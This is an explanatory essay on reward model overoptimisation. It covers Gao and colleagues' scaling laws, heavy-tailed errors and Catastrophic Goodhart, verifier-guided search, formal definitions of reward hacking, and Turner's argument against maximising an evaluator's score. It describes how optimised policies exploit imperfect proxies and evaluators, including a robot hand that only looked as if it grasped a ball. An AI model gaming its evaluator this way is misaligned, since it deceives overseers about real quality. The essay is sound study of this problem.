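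Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes with optimisation against a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" preferences. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those preferences to serve as proxies. As optimisation increased, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising.

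They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and defined d as its square root. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true reward above the starting policy's average followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The reward is highest at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

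| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d) fitted better.

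Gao and colleagues attribute most of the difference in slope between the proxy's score and the true reward (the shortfall in α) to regressional errors, and β to extremal errors. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same point. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

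Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should delay the decline. If the distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra reward of βd ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, the predicted reward is 1.2 for one round and 4 for four rounds. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that each new reward model is as reliable around the policy's new behaviour as the first one was at the start. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so retraining does not remove regressional errors.

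### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the largest permitted KL divergence and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

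σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The data limit the policy's gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about any others. At most, it can choose the best of the roughly 2pM known and relevant answers. The expected maximum of n normal values is at most σ√(2 ln n), the same bound that applies to a tree of plans. With p = 1, this allows a gain of 3.8σ from 600 comparisons and 5.2σ from 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by just over a third.

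The formula also suggests that K should grow at the same rate as ln(pM), because slower growth wastes data and faster growth risks overoptimisation. Since the divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to ln n − 1, the number of answers to choose from can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences for training proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, while curves in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and when the preferences contained no noise, the two best fits differed clearly only for the larger proxies. In some cases, the true reward might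 have peaked beyond 8,192 answers, which the experiments could not detect.

### Why the tails of the errors matter

When errors are independent and normal, options with higher scores are better on average. Whether this holds for other errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose an option's true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score is that value plus an independent error with variance 3. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

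| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

If errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 20 is far more likely to come from a large error than from a true value of 5, because a true value of 5 is so rare. Among the highest scores, a higher score then predicts a worse option. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law and shows that it occurs if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Normal errors produce only a weak form.

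*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting KL divergence does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors. Suppose the reward under the starting policy consists only of such errors. A new policy that behaves the same way 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers scoring above 100 raises the average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead gives answers scoring above 10,000 in one case out of 10,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.002. A policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high false reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, even if its true quality does not improve.

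If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested two public reward models for light tails. The rewards that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 chatbot answers looked approximately normal. Results on random text were less clear. They also used an optimisation method to find text with an unusually high reward. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot but only about 0.02 more reward. This is evidence for light tails, though no search could cover all possible text.

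Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true reward decline. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depend on the true value, and they give an example in which light-tailed errors can still cause a decline. Let the true value be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options receive an exact score. An exact score of 8 requires a true value eight standard deviations above the mean, but a noisy score of 8 requires an error of only about four standard deviations. Almost all of the highest scores therefore belong to options with true values between −1 and 1. A reward model might behave similarly if the features that inflate its scores also make answers worse, as unnecessary length does.

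### Searching through partial answers

Best-of-n sampling chooses among complete answers, but a program can also use tree search to build an answer step by step. A language model proposes several next steps, a second network called a *verifier* scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the best ones.

For the same amount of generated text, choosing at every step applies much more optimisation than choosing among complete solutions. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the program generates four candidates for each step and keeps the one with the highest score. It generates 40 steps, the same number as in four complete solutions. Choosing the best of four complete solutions gives a KL divergence of 0.64. Choosing the best of four at each step gives ten times as much, 6.4, if the candidates always differ. Reaching that divergence by choosing among complete solutions would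 take about 1,600 of them.

With the invented α and β above, this would raise the true reward from 0.64 to 0.93, although the search would already be past the peak of 1.00. These figures are rough, because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimisation methods. They say they did not test beam search, which keeps several of the best partial answers at each step. Aouad and colleagues tested only methods that choose among complete answers or change their probabilities. Both studies therefore support a peak in true reward under tree search only by analogy.

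How much search helps also depends on how often a wrong answer can fool the verifier. In a hypothetical case, a language model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. One attempt in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier rates above everything else, and the verifier ranks all other solutions correctly. With N attempts, the chosen solution is correct if at least one attempt is correct and none fools the verifier, which has probability

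0.999ᴺ − 0.899ᴺ

| Attempts | Correct with this verifier | Correct with an exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 44 | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | nearly 100% |

More search helps while the program still risks finding no correct solution. After about 44 attempts, another attempt mainly adds a chance of producing a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. If the check is exact, as in AlphaProof, more attempts never reduce accuracy. The best number of attempts depends on the problem. If the model succeeded in only 1% of its attempts, the best number would be about 240, and the program would be right 72% of the time.

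### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

The peak in the true reward is an empirical finding about particular reward models. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask more generally whether improving a policy according to the proxy could ever make it worse according to the true reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts this definition to dynamics models.

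In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never scores a worse result above a better one, though it can score them equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic scores a clean attic, worth 1 to the owner, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

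Such safe proxies are rare. As with two dynamics models, two reward functions on the set of all policies are hackable unless they rank the policies identically or one of them is constant. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, yet cannot be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visits to states and actions do not all lie on a single line. A tree search that compares a fixed list of plans is a finite case, but the theorem only establishes that a safe proxy exists. A designer who does not know the true reward cannot tell whether a given proxy is safe.

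Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because optimising a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking in practice. They cite a 2022 empirical study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. This definition would not count every decline after a peak as hacking. In the best-of-n example, the true reward peaks at 148 answers but falls below the starting policy's only at about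 24 million. A program that chose among 60,000 answers would therefore be past the peak but would not be hacking the reward.

### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

A planner can go wrong because its dynamics model or its reward is false. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every failure caused by a false dynamics model can be recast as one caused by a false reward. Suppose the real environment ranks policy A above policy B and the model ranks B above A. Then some false reward also ranks B above A under the real dynamics. For each action in a state, this reward equals the discounted number of times B takes that action there minus the discounted number of times A does.

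In the earlier room example, the right door leads to a state worth 1 and the left door to a pit, but the model predicts a treasure behind the left door. Policy A opens the right door and policy B opens the left. A false reward of +1 for opening the left door and −1 for opening the right one makes B score higher than A, as the false model does. This reward reproduces the model's mistaken ranking of A and B, but it may rank other policies differently from the model.

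However, an error in the reward function cannot always be reproduced by an error in the dynamics model. For example, one reward function might give 1 whenever the agent takes action 1, and another might give 1 whenever it takes action 2. The first ranks always taking action 1 above always taking action 2, and the second ranks them the other way. No error in the dynamics model could reverse either ranking, because the reward for these two policies does not depend on the states they reach. Reward errors are therefore the more general problem, and a more accurate dynamics model cannot correct them.

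### Whether agents should maximise an evaluator's score

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that designers should not build agents that choose plans by maximising an evaluator's score. Suppose an evaluator predicts how much a homeowner would approve of each cleaning plan, and a robot searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval. Some plan probably fools the evaluator, and a more capable search is more likely to find it. The evaluator would have to be right about every plan the robot could think of, which becomes harder as the robot becomes more capable. Turner proposed instead an agent that cares about the clean house itself, and so has no reason to look for a plan that merely gets a high score.

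One objection is that the alternative also needs an evaluator. An agent that cares about clean houses still has to compare plans using learned estimates that can be wrong. If it examined millions of plans and took the one with the highest estimate, the optimizer's curse would apply to it as well. A defender of the argument can answer that such an agent would have a reason to guard against its own mistakes, because a mistaken estimate would leave the house dirty. It could distrust a plan with a surprisingly high estimate, search less, or check the result. An agent that wants only the score has no such reason, because it loses nothing when the evaluator is wrong.

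Optimising against an imperfect evaluator is often useful. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, choosing among more answers improved the true reward up to a peak, and better reward models raised that peak. These results support limiting the search more than they support abandoning evaluators. Existing methods such as KL budgets and quantilizers impose such limits. But developers have to know roughly where the peak lies, and they cannot find it from the proxy's score, which keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall.

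Skalse and colleagues take a position between the two. They regard learned rewards as almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also suggest alternatives to reward maximisation, such as imitation learning. None of these experiments compares an agent that pursues a high score with one that pursues the outcome, so the evidence about overoptimisation supports Turner's premise more directly than his proposed alternative.

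### How far the analogy with value functions goes

Search selects for errors in value functions and reward models in the same way, but the two have different sources of correction.

A value function estimates the true objective, such as a chess program's chances of winning, and the end of the game gives a result that doesn't depend on the estimate. Searching deeper can also help directly, because a search that reaches checkmate no longer needs the value function. Search against a reward model has no such endpoint. Examining more answers only finds ones with higher predicted approval, and a perfect search would return the answer the model scores highest, whether or not people would prefer it.

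The difference is one of degree. Some value functions get no correction either, such as those learned from fixed recordings, because the program has no data on the results of its own plans. Reward models can also be retrained on fresh human comparisons of the answers that the optimised policy now produces, which is similar to the data aggregation used to repair dynamics models.

New comparisons correct the reward model only to the extent that labellers judge them correctly. Gao and colleagues note that labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it had grasped a ball. More comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced that behaviour, but a sensor in the hand would have revealed the mistake. The experiments by Gao and colleagues exclude this problem because the model that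 supplied the preferences also defined the true reward.
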